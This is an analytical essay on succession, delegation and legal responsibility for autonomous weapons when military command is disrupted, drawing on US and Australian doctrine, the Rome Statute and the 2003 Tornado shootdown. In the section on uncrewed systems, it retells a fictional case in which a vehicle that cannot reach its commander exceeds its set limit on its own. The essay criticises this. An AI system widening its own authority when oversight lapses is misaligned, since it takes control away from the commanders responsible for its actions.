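# Who may exercise authority over military AI when the chain of command is disrupted

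## What does it mean for command over military AI to be disrupted?

Command over military artificial intelligence is disrupted when the person entitled to direct a system cannot do so, or when the people receiving orders can no longer tell whose orders count. The cause may be a missile, a jammer, a forged message, a dispute over who is in charge or a fault at a satellite company, and the system itself may be undamaged and still running. Two kinds of system bear directly on the use of force. An autonomous weapon system, as defined in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, can select and engage targets once activated without further intervention by an operator. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to the people who decide. Both are subject to a chain of command, the line of commanders through which orders pass from a political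 leader down to a unit.

### How an order reaches a weapon

*Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Cherry and Johnson, two US officers who taught international law at the Naval War College, describes how orders reach an autonomous weapon in the American system. The President and the Secretary of Defense give strategic direction. A commander turns it into objectives and guidance, within rules of engagement, the directives that set when and how far forces may fight. Staff identify possible targets and check each one against the guidance, the rules and the law of armed conflict. They then match weapons to targets and estimate how much each option might harm civilians. The commander approves, rejects or amends the plan. The order goes to a unit, which does its own detailed planning and sends out the weapon with limits already set. These may be a period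 of time, an area and a list of permitted targets, or sometimes only the life of its battery.

After approving an attack, the commander must still suspend or cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The US Law of War Manual, which Cherry and Johnson quote, places such duties on persons, not weapons. They conclude that existing law and policy provide enough command and control for autonomous weapons. That may well be true while everyone is at their post, but the procedure needs someone to be reachable throughout, including the hours when the weapon is in the air and the headquarters may itself come under attack.

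Command also requires a specific person to hold it. Under the Australian Defence Force's basic doctrine on the subject, *Command* (2024), the authority to command belongs to an individual, never to an institution or group. The Chief of the Defence Force holds it by statute and assigns it to other commanders. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* similarly defines command and control as something a "properly designated commander" exercises. If that commander is killed, the right to give orders does not remain with the equipment.

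### Authority, technical control and responsibility

Being "in control" of a weapon can mean having the authority to direct it, having the ability to direct it, or being responsible for what it does. These differences rarely matter in a working headquarters, but after a strike on the headquarters, the authority, the ability and the responsibility may each belong to a different person.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
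|---|---|---|
| Authority | The recognised right to give orders or approve the use of force, held through appointment or delegation | A brigade commander may approve an attack because the army appointed her to that post. |
| Technical control | The practical ability to make a system act or stop, through a console, credentials, software access or possession | A technician with the password can send a drone home, whatever his rank. |
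| Responsibility | Being answerable, legally or professionally, for what one ordered, did or failed to prevent | The commander who approved a strike answers for it although a sergeant launched the weapon. |
| Succession | The passing of a whole office or command to the next eligible person | The second-in-command takes over the brigade when its commander dies. |
| Delegation | A grant of some of a superior's powers to a subordinate, while the superior stays accountable | A commander lets a captain approve strikes on small boats and keeps warships for herself. |
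| Contingency delegation | A delegation written beforehand that takes effect only under stated conditions, such as loss of contact | The same captain may approve strikes on warships once two hours have passed without contact. |
| Default transfer | The passing of effective command to whoever has technical control, because no rule or working safeguard assigns it elsewhere | With every officer out of reach, the person at the console decides what the weapons attack. |

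Military writers often use "control" on its own to mean something other than technical control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine in which control is a form of authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of other organisations. Technical control carries no authority, since even a thief with the password has it.

Nuclear planners make the same distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired US general Jack Shanahan (2025), separates the President's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons from the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that carry it out. Either the authority or the system that carries it out can survive the loss of the other.

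Responsibility does not always match authority or control. An Australian commander who delegates stays accountable for the mission and for her subordinates' lives, and she answers for what happens on her watch regardless of her personal knowledge or fault. She may therefore be answerable for weapons she can no longer reach. Someone who uses the console without authority may also be answerable for what he does there.

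Succession and delegation are easy to confuse because in both a junior ends up deciding. Succession replaces the holder of a post. PBS reports that Ahmad Vahidi became acting head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in 2026 after an attack killed his predecessor, and that the leadership later confirmed him. In delegation, the superior keeps her post and remains responsible for the powers she delegated. Her death then creates a problem, because a captain she delegated to still has his list of permitted strikes, but the person who was responsible for it is dead.

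### Five kinds of disruption

If jamming cuts the link to a commander who is still alive, she keeps her authority and will want to use it when the link returns. If a deputy declares himself commander after ten minutes of static, the two may give the same weapons different orders before they can speak to each other. The right response is to use another way of reaching her, along with instructions that cover the gap. The Australian Defence Force recommends a ranked plan of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency communications, in which the backups do not rely solely on the primary method. It also relies on mission command, in which subordinates understand the commander's purpose well enough to keep making decisions without new orders.

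If a commander is dead or unconscious, someone else has to take over the office, and a spare radio won't help. Armed forces have rules of succession for this, but it is hard to tell when they apply because a dead commander and a broken link both produce silence. An air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war that began in February 2026. His foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was in the same compound and survived. In The Irish Times' *‘Everything was wrecked’* (2026), Araghchi recalls being cut off from everything for three days while he tried to find out who was alive. If a foreign minister in the capital needed that long, the crew of a distant launcher is unlikely to know within minutes. Rules that treat silence as death will sometimes replace a living commander, but waiting for proof will sometimes leave the post empty while weapons are in the air.

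Forged orders can disrupt command even when the communications link works and the commander is unhurt. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use deepfakes, convincing artificial audio or video, to fabricate statements by senior political or military leaders. The remedy is to authenticate each order before acting on it. The extra channels that help against jamming can do harm here, because each gives a forger another way in. Strict authentication can also lead forces to reject a genuine order from the rightful successor if the codes were destroyed with the headquarters.

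Authentication can't settle a dispute between rival commanders, because both can prove who they are and the dispute is about which of them has the right to give orders. Only a rule of precedence, or a higher body that both sides accept, can settle that. The nearest recent example also comes from Iran. In early March 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian announced that an interim leadership council had asked the armed forces to refrain from certain attacks. The National's editorial *It’s not clear who is really in control in Iran* (2026) points out that Pezeshkian has no authority over military matters. The Revolutionary Guard, which holds the ballistic missiles and many of the attack drones, had answered only to Khamenei, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). Araghchi had already told an interviewer that units were isolated and acting on general instructions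 given in advance.

The outlet adds that this could have been an excuse for attacks on neighbouring states. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* is even more doubtful, since Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day alone, which does not look like the work of disorganised units. The opening does look coordinated, but instructions written beforehand would be expected to produce that too. The episode is therefore weak evidence of a contest for command, and better evidence that outsiders, and perhaps insiders, could not tell who held it.

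A supplier can stop a force even when its commanders are all alive, in agreement and reachable. During a US Navy test in August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report. The outage cut technical control of the boats without changing who had authority over them, so appointing a new commander would not have helped. A second network, contract terms that guarantee service, or boats that could operate sensibly on their own might have helped. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues in the same report that the service is cheap and widely available enough to be worth the risk of an outage.

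That argument is easier to accept for accidents than for deliberate decisions. Reuters had earlier reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, switched off Starlink access for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. A person outside the chain of command who can cut access like this has something close to a veto over an operation, but no authority over it.

A single event can disrupt command in several ways at once. One missile can kill the commander, cut the communications link and destroy the codes a successor would need to prove who he is.

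### What changes when the force is a machine

Like an autonomous system, a platoon that loses contact carries on. Cherry and Johnson note that Marines and autonomous systems both have some freedom in how they carry out a mission, within limits that others have set. The comparison is fair as far as the limits go, but it breaks down when circumstances change in a way that the people who set them did not foresee, because Marines can then hold their fire, send a runner, or conclude that their lieutenant would not have wanted them to continue.

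A weapon is governed only by its permission state, the set of actions its software may execute at a given moment without new human input. The commander's death does not change that set unless a designer programmed it to change when contact is lost. In Cherry and Johnson's account of the law, a commander's approval remains valid only while the expected civilian harm stays proportionate, up to the attack itself. The software's permission does not lapse in this way unless someone designs it to. It lasts until a time limit, a boundary, an empty battery or a new message ends it. The weapon can therefore still be able to strike after the legal approval has lapsed.

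Some machines stop when they lose their link, as the Navy's boats did when Starlink failed. By contrast, China appears to be pursuing algorithms that keep a swarm (a group of drones that coordinate with one another) working together as individual links degrade, according to DroneXL (2026). Hepworth and colleagues favour giving machines this sort of leeway, because a system that depends on a continuous link is vulnerable to interference. They describe this as authority delegated to a machine within a human commander's intent. They also hold that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a system, so humans remain responsible. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, on a recent trial, takes the same position on responsibility. Even on their view, then, a dead commander's duty to call off an attack has to pass to another human being, not to the weapon.

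The other change is in how many units one person can command. The Australian Defence Force's rule of thumb is that one person can effectively command three to seven subordinate organisations. Each of those has its own commander, who can query an order or refuse an unlawful one. Drones remove that layer of commanders. China's military claims that a single soldier can control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays a state television broadcast. DroneXL cautions that such an operator supervises the swarm and does not pilot each aircraft. In a US demonstration that DefenseScoop (2026) covered, one operator commanded three types of armed drone in nearly simultaneous strikes. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London think tank RUSI, says that today's swarms are really one operator with several platforms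 and that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

So the figure of 200 is a claim from an interested party. But supervision alone is enough to raise the problem for command if one login can start or stop the whole group. A usurper must persuade a rifle company's officers and soldiers to obey him, but he may need only the console to take over a swarm. That makes default transfer much easier than it has been with human troops.

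### A hypothetical case: twenty munitions over the sea

A brigade commander approves the use of 20 loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area before striking. Her approval lasts six hours and covers only two classes of enemy warship within a 10 by 15 km area of sea. After one hour, a missile hits her headquarters and she stops answering. The munitions are undamaged, and their software permits attacks for five more hours.

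A captain is next in line and has the best claim to command, but he is out of contact and has no technical control. A sergeant logged in at the console can redirect or stop the munitions, and a contractor with administrator access could change the limits themselves or lock the sergeant out, but neither has an obvious claim to command. A colonel from another unit is nearby and outranks everyone within reach, though nobody has appointed him over this brigade or its weapons.

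- Does the commander's approval still stand, when nobody knows whether she is alive?
- In the third hour a ship of an approved class enters the area with a fishing boat alongside. Whose duty is it to call off the attack?
- Stopping, recalling, securing and reporting are protective actions, which a force may allow to someone who could never order a strike. May the sergeant take them if nobody wrote that permission down?
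- May the sergeant go further, and send a munition against a warship just outside the area that the commander would plainly have wanted to hit?
- Does the colonel's rank give him any right over another unit's weapons, and must the sergeant obey him?
- A voice on the radio claims to be the captain and asks for a larger area. How can anyone at the console check?
- On whose word, if anyone's, may the contractor change the software, and what happens if his company's network goes down?
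- The captain regains contact in the fourth hour and learns that the colonel has already used six munitions. Whose orders count from then on, and who answers for the six?

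## Who takes over when a commander is lost?

In the US armed forces, the next commander is usually the most senior eligible person who already belongs to the unit. The Army, the Navy and the Defense Department each have their own rules for choosing a successor, based on some mix of office, rank, eligibility and presence. None of the rules below selects a successor for their ability to operate the equipment, although the Navy will pass over an officer who lacks the technical qualifications for a particular vessel.

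| Situation | Who takes over | What the rule selects on | Does technical skill or access count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Army unit's commander dies, is disabled or is absent | The senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit and present for duty | Assignment, rank, presence, eligibility | No |
| Army troops face an emergency or are cut off in battle | The senior soldier among them, temporarily | Presence, rank | No |
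| Separate Army commands join | The senior eligible officer present for duty with them | Presence, rank, eligibility | No |
| A Navy ship loses its captain | The executive officer (second-in-command), then the next in rank among eligible officers aboard | Office, then rank, presence, eligibility | Only as part of eligibility for command at sea |
| A nuclear submarine loses its captain | As on a ship, but from officers qualified in submarines and reactors | Office, then rank, presence, eligibility | Yes, as an added qualification |
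| An admiral is incapacitated in battle | The next eligible officer in the flagship, provisionally | Presence, rank, eligibility | No |
| The Secretary of Defense dies, resigns or cannot serve | The Deputy Secretary, then a list of other officials | Office, Senate confirmation | No |

### The Army's ordinary rule and its emergency rule

Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), an officer's authority to command comes from both grade and assignment. If a unit's commander dies, becomes disabled, retires, moves to another post or is temporarily absent, the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit takes over. Officers come first, followed by warrant officers, cadets, sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, specialists and privates. If no officers are left, the next higher commander appoints one, and a cadet or enlisted soldier from the unit holds temporary command until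 the new officer arrives.

Assignment can count for more than rank. The regulation gives the example of a headquarters company, the small unit that supports a division's staff. If the company's commander is away, its executive officer takes over rather than the division commander, who far outranks everyone in the company.

Some officers cannot command despite their rank, including chaplains and, while they hold that job, inspectors general. Program executive officers, who manage the development and purchase of equipment, normally may not take command of troops either, so the officer who knows a weapon best may be ineligible to lead the unit that uses it. No civilian except the President may exercise command. With authorisation from the President or the Secretary of Defense, an allied officer may direct the operations of US Army units but may not command American soldiers.

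The ordinary rule applies when a commander is dead, disabled or absent. Jamming alone does not trigger it, because a brigade commander who is cut off but alive and at her post is none of these. The regulation makes communication a condition only for the Army's largest commands, whose commanders may keep command during a short absence if they have "reasonable communication" with headquarters and are not physically disabled. It has no matching rule for a brigade commander who is present but unreachable.

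The emergency rule comes closer to covering a disrupted chain of command. The senior soldier at the scene of an emergency takes temporary command and control of the soldiers present, and the same applies to troops separated from their parent unit on the battlefield. Separation is enough to trigger the rule, so nobody has to find out whether the commander is alive. But the rule gives authority only over "the Soldiers present", so it does not cover a munition circling over the sea.

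Except in urgent cases, a temporary commander may not alter or annul the permanent commander's standing orders without authority from the next higher command. The regulation does not define an urgent case, which matters a great deal when the orders concern weapons already in flight. A successor takes on responsibility for the unit's public property and for all orders in force, which implies that a dead commander's orders remain valid until someone with authority changes them.

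These succession rules are the same in substance as those in the U.S. Army's *AR 600–20* (2025), which the 2026 edition replaced. Neither set mentions autonomous weapons, so a successor has to work out what taking over such a weapon involves. The omission is not necessarily a fault, since a rule about people can still work when their weapons change.

### What the Navy adds

*United States Navy Regulations Chapter 10* puts a ship's executive officer first in line to take command. Next is the highest-ranking of the other line officers who are eligible for command at sea, regularly attached to the ship and on board. (Line officers belong to the Navy's general command branch, unlike its doctors or chaplains.) Officers designated for engineering duty may succeed to command only on shore, even if they understand a ship's machinery better than anyone else aboard.

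On a nuclear submarine, only officers who are qualified in submarines and currently qualified to supervise, operate and maintain the reactor plant can succeed to command. Command passes to the most senior of them, even if a junior officer knows the reactor better. An armed force could likewise require anyone who might take over autonomous weapons to hold a current qualification on the system. That would shorten the list of successors, and after heavy losses there might be nobody left on it.

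The Navy's rule for succession in battle is the best suited to cases where a headquarters is destroyed. If an admiral is incapacitated, the next eligible officer aboard the flagship takes command provisionally. He must report the loss as soon as he can to both the permanent successor and the admiral's immediate superior. His command ends when the permanent successor announces that he has taken over. The rule puts someone in charge at once and makes clear when the provisional command ends, but it depends on the permanent successor eventually being able to communicate.

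Commanders can also settle the order of succession beforehand. Under the U.S. Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990), as amended in 2002, a fleet commander may prescribe the order among the officers he has put in charge of task forces, including succession to his own post. These orders remain in effect after his death until his successor or a higher authority revokes them. An officer does not gain the power to issue them just for being the most senior one present. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Precedence, Authority and Command* places the same restriction on the power to appoint task-force commanders.

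According to the Code of Federal Regulations, an officer who takes command because the commander has died or is incapacitated has the same authority and responsibility as that commander. An officer who fills in during a temporary absence must not change the existing organisation and signs official letters as "Acting".

Navy rules even allow a subordinate to remove a living commander, by placing him under arrest or on the sick list, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The subordinate must be next in succession and unable to refer the matter to a common superior. He must have investigated as fully as he can, and he must be certain that the commander is not following instructions unknown to him. A deputy who has lost communications can easily show that he was unable to reach a superior, but he would find it very hard to be certain about his commander's instructions, because he has little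 idea what the commander has been told. The rule would not justify the deputy in the previous section, who declares himself commander after ten minutes of static.

The Air Force and the Space Force follow a separate instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *Appointment to and Assumption of Command* (2023). When forces from several services serve together, the Army and Navy regulations both give command to the highest-ranking eligible officer, unless the President directs otherwise.

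### The top of the Defense Department

Rank matters much less at the top of the department, where succession goes by office. The December 2020 presidential order *Providing an Order of Succession Within the Department of Defense* (Federal Register, 2020) sets out 18 tiers of officials who would act as Secretary of Defense. The Deputy Secretary comes first, followed by the civilian heads of the military departments and the Under Secretary for Policy. Within a tier, the official appointed earliest goes first. If officials were appointed on the same date, the one who took the oath earliest goes first.

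The order also excludes some people who might seem obvious candidates. Someone who holds a listed office only in an acting capacity does not join the line of succession by doing so, even if he runs the under secretary's staff. An acting Secretary must hold an appointment that required Senate confirmation, and the President may depart from the list where the law permits.

Defense News' *As term winds down, Trump shifts Pentagon line of succession* reports that presidents have moved roles up and down this list depending on who was filling them. It also distinguishes the order of succession from the chain of command. The list shows who would fill one civilian office, so an official in the tenth tier does not become every general's superior while the first nine are alive. The order takes effect when the Secretary has died, resigned or "otherwise become unable" to do the job, but it doesn't specify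 who decides when that has happened. The department therefore has the same problem as the brigade when a superior is silent.

### Liability without the right to command

Article 43 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a party's armed forces to be under a command responsible to that party for the conduct of its subordinates, which lawyers call responsible command. The rule lets each state decide who succeeds a lost commander, as long as someone is in command. An hour's confusion after a missile strike would hardly breach the requirement, but a plan to leave weapons running indefinitely with nobody in charge would be much harder to reconcile with it.

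Command responsibility is a different doctrine, under which a superior can be criminally liable for what subordinates do. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies it to a military commander whose forces commit crimes covered by the treaty. Prosecutors must show that:

- the forces were under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control;
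- the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to commit them;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

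The article also covers a "person effectively acting as a military commander". Such a de facto commander needs no commission, appointment or place in the line of succession. Otherwise, a warlord could escape liability by pointing out that nobody had appointed him. The United States has not joined the court, so a US court-martial would not apply the article itself, but the article still shows how the doctrine works.

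Effective control can make a person liable for what a force does, but it does not entitle him to command that force. An officer who bluffs his way into command of a company and then lets it shoot prisoners can be guilty because the soldiers obeyed him, even if they were wrong to obey. Article 28 gives him duties to prevent, repress and report crimes, which are not reasons to start new attacks. These duties come close to protective actions such as recalling a weapon. It would be odd for the law to punish someone for failing to stop a crime if he had no right to stop it. The doctrine therefore gives some support to a sergeant who calls off an unlawful attack, but none to the idea that whoever can operate a weapon should take charge of it.

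The words "within his or her power" also matter to a commander whose communications link is jammed. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. A brigade commander who cannot reach her munitions has a similar defence for the hours she is out of contact. That defence would not excuse sending them out with no plan for losing contact, if she could foresee the danger. Criminal law is narrower here than the Australian doctrine, under which a commander can be accountable without being personally at fault.

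### When the subordinate is a machine

Article 28 concerns crimes that "forces" commit. A loitering munition has no intentions and cannot be a defendant. If it hits a fishing boat through an error no human intended, there may be no underlying crime for a superior to have prevented, in which case the doctrine would not apply.

Alessandra Spadaro takes roughly this view in *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (2023). She argues that superior responsibility rests on a relationship between people, so it cannot apply between a commander and a weapon, although a commander can still be liable for human subordinates who use the weapon to commit crimes. Peter Margulies argues in *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017) that the doctrine should extend further and hold commanders responsible for autonomous weapons. He would expect commanders to monitor the systems and keep adjusting the limits on them.

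Spadaro's reading fits the text better, but Margulies better answers the worry that a commander could avoid liability by replacing soldiers with machines. Cherry and Johnson's account is consistent with Spadaro's. Hepworth and colleagues seem closer to Margulies when they write about delegating authority to a machine, but they too keep responsibility with humans.

The choice between the two readings matters less when the chain of command is broken. Suppose that the brigade commander is dead and one of her munitions is about to hit the fishing boat. The captain who should succeed her doesn't know about it and has no radio to reach the weapon. The sergeant can see the boat and could send the munition away, but perhaps nobody has made that his duty. On Spadaro's reading, prosecutors would look for a human who committed a crime and might not find one. On Margulies's reading, they would look for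 a commander who failed to supervise the weapon, but the brigade commander was dead and the captain had no way to reach it. Extending the doctrine to machines helps most when a living superior can supervise them. After a strike on the headquarters, it matters more whether somebody had already given the sergeant a clear duty to intervene.

### The rules applied to the twenty munitions

Suppose that the hypothetical brigade belongs to the US Army and that the captain is its most senior survivor. If the commander is dead or disabled, the captain is next in line under the ordinary rule. His broken radio does not obviously disqualify him, because "present for duty" describes a soldier's status, not whether he can communicate. He may therefore be entitled to command the brigade without knowing it. The regulation does not settle whether a person can assume a command that he has not heard is vacant.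 If the commander is alive but cut off by jamming, she still holds the post, so there is no vacancy for the captain to fill.

Under the emergency rule, the sergeant has temporary command of a group cut off from the brigade if he is its senior soldier. It is doubtful that this command extends to the munitions, because the rule refers to "the Soldiers present". A broader reading would treat the munitions as equipment that comes with the group, along with the orders already in force. Even then, he would inherit the commander's approval with the same limits on time, targets and area.

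On that reading, sending a munition against a warship outside the area would alter her orders, which he may do only in an urgent case. He might well think it urgent if the ship was getting away. The regulation's exception does not distinguish between stopping an attack and widening one, which is its most worrying gap for weapons of this kind. There is still a good argument for treating the two differently, because the commander's approval came with the duty to cancel that Cherry and Johnson describe. Calling a munition away from the fishing boat can therefore count as carrying out her orders, but attacking beyond the boundary cannot.

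A force could remove the doubt by giving whoever is at the console, however junior, written authority to stop and recall but not to launch. Navy rules already do something similar for sentries, who have authority over all persons on their posts, within the limits stated in their orders.

The colonel's authority is less clear. He outranks everyone, but the ordinary rule excludes him because he is not assigned to the brigade. Two other rules might put him in command of the sergeant. If he reaches the console during the emergency, he becomes the senior officer among the troops at the scene. If his unit and the brigade's survivors join, the senior eligible officer present for duty commands them both unless the President directs otherwise. Until he arrives, his rank gives him no clear right over the brigade's weapons. The sergeant would be wise to ask which rule the colonel is relying on.

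The contractor is a civilian, so he cannot exercise command, even though he has the administrator password. He may change the munitions' limits only if someone with the authority to change them directs him to. It is unclear whether the sergeant could do so, because temporary command over the soldiers present does not obviously extend to a company's employee.

The Army lets a commander assume command orally when circumstances require it, with a memorandum to follow as soon as possible. This is sensible in a battle, but the provision includes no way to check who is speaking, so the sergeant would have to rely on other codes or procedures to verify the voice on the radio.

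When the captain returns in the fourth hour, whether the colonel keeps command depends on which rule he used to take it. Under the Navy's battle rule, a provisional commander gives way when the proper successor announces himself. The Army's temporary commander stays until the proper appointing authority replaces him or makes him permanent, so a colonel who had validly taken temporary command would not lose it just because the captain found a working radio. If the colonel never had a valid claim, the captain's orders count from the moment the captain takes over. The colonel is answerable for the six munitions as the commander who used them if his claim was valid, and if it wasn't, he is still answerable for them and must also explain why he was giving orders.

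## How has advance delegation worked in conventional war?

Succession rules decide who takes over, but the successor may be out of reach for hours, and operators still have to act in the meantime. Armed forces prepare for this by delegating authority in advance. They give a unit a purpose, limits and permission to act within them, so that it can keep fighting if it loses contact with headquarters. Iran's forces fought on in this way in 2026 after losing their leaders, though advance delegation may also explain why Iranian drones hit a port in Oman, a country that had been mediating for Iran. In 2003, a partly cut-off American battery fired under its standing permission and killed two British airmen. People decided to fire in these cases, so the cases are evidence about human units, not AI.

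### Mission command

Most Western armies delegate through mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and limits, then lets them choose the means. The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) describes a commander using orders "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, how the commander plans to carry it out and the situation it should produce. Disciplined initiative means using one's own judgement to produce that situation while staying within the limits.

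Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a supply column can get away. Her radio fails, and the enemy starts crossing at a ford a kilometre downstream. If she knows why the bridge matters, she can move half her platoon to the ford without asking anyone. If her orders mentioned only the bridge, she may stay there while the enemy attacks the column.

Hepworth and colleagues trace the practice back about 150 years to the Prussian army. It is now NATO's overarching command philosophy, although armies that claim to follow it differ considerably in how they apply it. Its main advantage in a crisis is that these armies also work this way on ordinary days, so a lieutenant who is used to making her own decisions doesn't have to learn a new system when the radio fails.

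The lieutenant may choose how to protect the column, but she can't decide to turn it round. Mission command also works better for short gaps in communication than for long ones, because the commander's intent may no longer make sense after several hours.

### What carries over to uncrewed systems

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They use "control" to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. Under meaningful human command, a commander would give the machine an intent and limits, as she would a lieutenant, and let it work out how to carry out that intent within those limits.

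They consider six principles of mission command and ask whether each can apply to a machine. Mutual trust cannot, because a machine doesn't trust anyone, although a commander can gain confidence in it through testing and experience. They think the other five can apply: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. However, the machine's "understanding" is only a working model of the mission, and its initiative has to stay within set bounds. They revise an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker, who gave a clear yes only to the acceptance of risk.

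Their case for the revision relies heavily on a fictional story. A commander under fire sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle must favour concealment over speed, and it must notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When it starts raising too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander hears about the detour when the vehicle is partway through it, and approves.

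Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it would between people. A human driver with a dying passenger might well have done the same. But the order did not cover what the vehicle should do if it couldn't reach the commander, and the vehicle responded by giving itself more freedom. That is much more dangerous in a weapon. The 20 munitions in the hypothetical case would be following the same logic if they treated a broken link as a reason to search outside their approved area. The commander's later approval can resolve the case of a late ambulance, but it can't undo a strike on the wrong ship, and the commander may be dead by then.

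The order needed a contingency delegation. It could have allowed the vehicle to add up to 5% without asking, up to 10% if it had tried and failed to reach the commander, and no more than that. Hepworth and colleagues mention a similar proposal by S. K. Devitt for "advance control directives", which set out what an autonomous system may do in a range of scenarios. Devitt based the idea on the instructions patients leave for their doctors in case they become unable to speak. The comparison is good, except that a doctor can use common sense to interpret a badly worded directive.

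### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defenders often have too little time to ask permission for each shot, so their commanders set a standing permission called a weapons control status. Will Thibeau, who directs a military project at the American think tank Claremont Institute, defines the three statuses in an opinion piece for Blaze Media.

| Status | What the unit may attack | What this would mean for an unidentified boat |
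|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Targets it must attack in self-defence, or that a specific order covers | The unit leaves it alone unless it attacks or a commander orders otherwise. |
| Weapons tight | Targets that it has positively identified as hostile | The unit leaves it alone until it knows the boat is hostile. |
| Weapons free | Any target that it has not positively identified as friendly | The status permits an attack, but the law of armed conflict still forbids attacks on civilians. |

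A commander can give different units different statuses, depending on the mission, the threat and the surroundings. Someone other than the unit's own commander can set its status. Under the U.S. Army's air-defence manual (2020), Army commanders command air-defence units, but control of their fires follows the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities. A battery can therefore lose contact with the headquarters that controls its fire while still being able to reach its own commander.

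A weapons control status works as advance delegation because a battery that loses contact still knows the last status it received. Air defenders call operating without contact "autonomous operation", although it has nothing to do with machine autonomy. The danger is that nobody can tighten the status when friendly aircraft start returning, so the crew must also be told in advance whether to keep their last status or switch to a stricter one, and after how long.

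### Could the statuses govern autonomous weapons?

Thibeau proposes that the US military use the same three statuses for autonomous weapons. A commander might set weapons tight or free in the Taiwan Strait, where Thibeau expects large warships and very little civilian traffic in a declared conflict zone. In a city such as Tehran, the status would be weapons hold, and a human would have to authorise each attack. Doctrine would reserve the most permissive statuses for places where military targets are easy to tell from civilians.

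The proposal has advantages. Crews and commanders already know the terms, and a status is easy to build into a weapon's permission state. Thibeau also points out that a status is a decision "with a name and an owner", so it is clear which commander answers for it. The order could also provide for loss of contact, for example by setting weapons tight for two hours after the last message and weapons hold after that.

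The main weakness of the statuses is how they treat civilians. Weapons free allows fire at anyone not identified as a friend, and a fishing crew has no military transponder to identify it as one. Weapons tight protects civilians better, but only if the identification is reliable, and in an autonomous weapon the software does the identifying. Thibeau accepts that this objection has force where it is hard to tell combatants from civilians, so he wants weapons hold in cities.

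A human can authorise each attack only while the link works. If an enemy jams it, a weapon on hold over a city does nothing. That is probably the right outcome, but troops relying on the weapon may suffer for it, so their commander will be tempted to set a looser status beforehand over the city, where it is most dangerous. An area that the commander judged simple at launch can also change. If a ferry full of evacuees enters the strait after the link is lost, the weapons free status is still in force.

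Some people distrust commanders with this power. Thibeau replies that the country already trusts them to set the same statuses for human crews, and that civilians already die when commanders choose badly. This reply is partly fair, but it assumes that the statuses restrain human crews reasonably well, and they failed to do so in one well-documented case.

### The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down

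On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their system sorts radar contacts by flight profile and other characteristics, and it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming directly towards them. The crew challenged it using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded signal, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

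The battery was partly cut off at the time because its communications suite was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, so the crew lacked the fullest available picture of the airspace around them. The board thought a better picture would probably have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

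Cut-off unit operation was one of eight contributory factors, and the summary does not rank them. The others were:

- the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq;
- rules of engagement that were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft;
- firing doctrine and training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system;
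- the battery's IFF procedures, because the crew had not loaded the codes for one of the modes that coalition aircraft used;
- a fault in the Tornado's own IFF, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning;
- aircraft routes and airspace rules that took too little account of where the Patriot batteries were;
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

The battery's isolation may also have contributed indirectly by making the missing codes harder to obtain. It is less clear how much the codes would have helped, since a power failure might have disabled every mode of the Tornado's IFF. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

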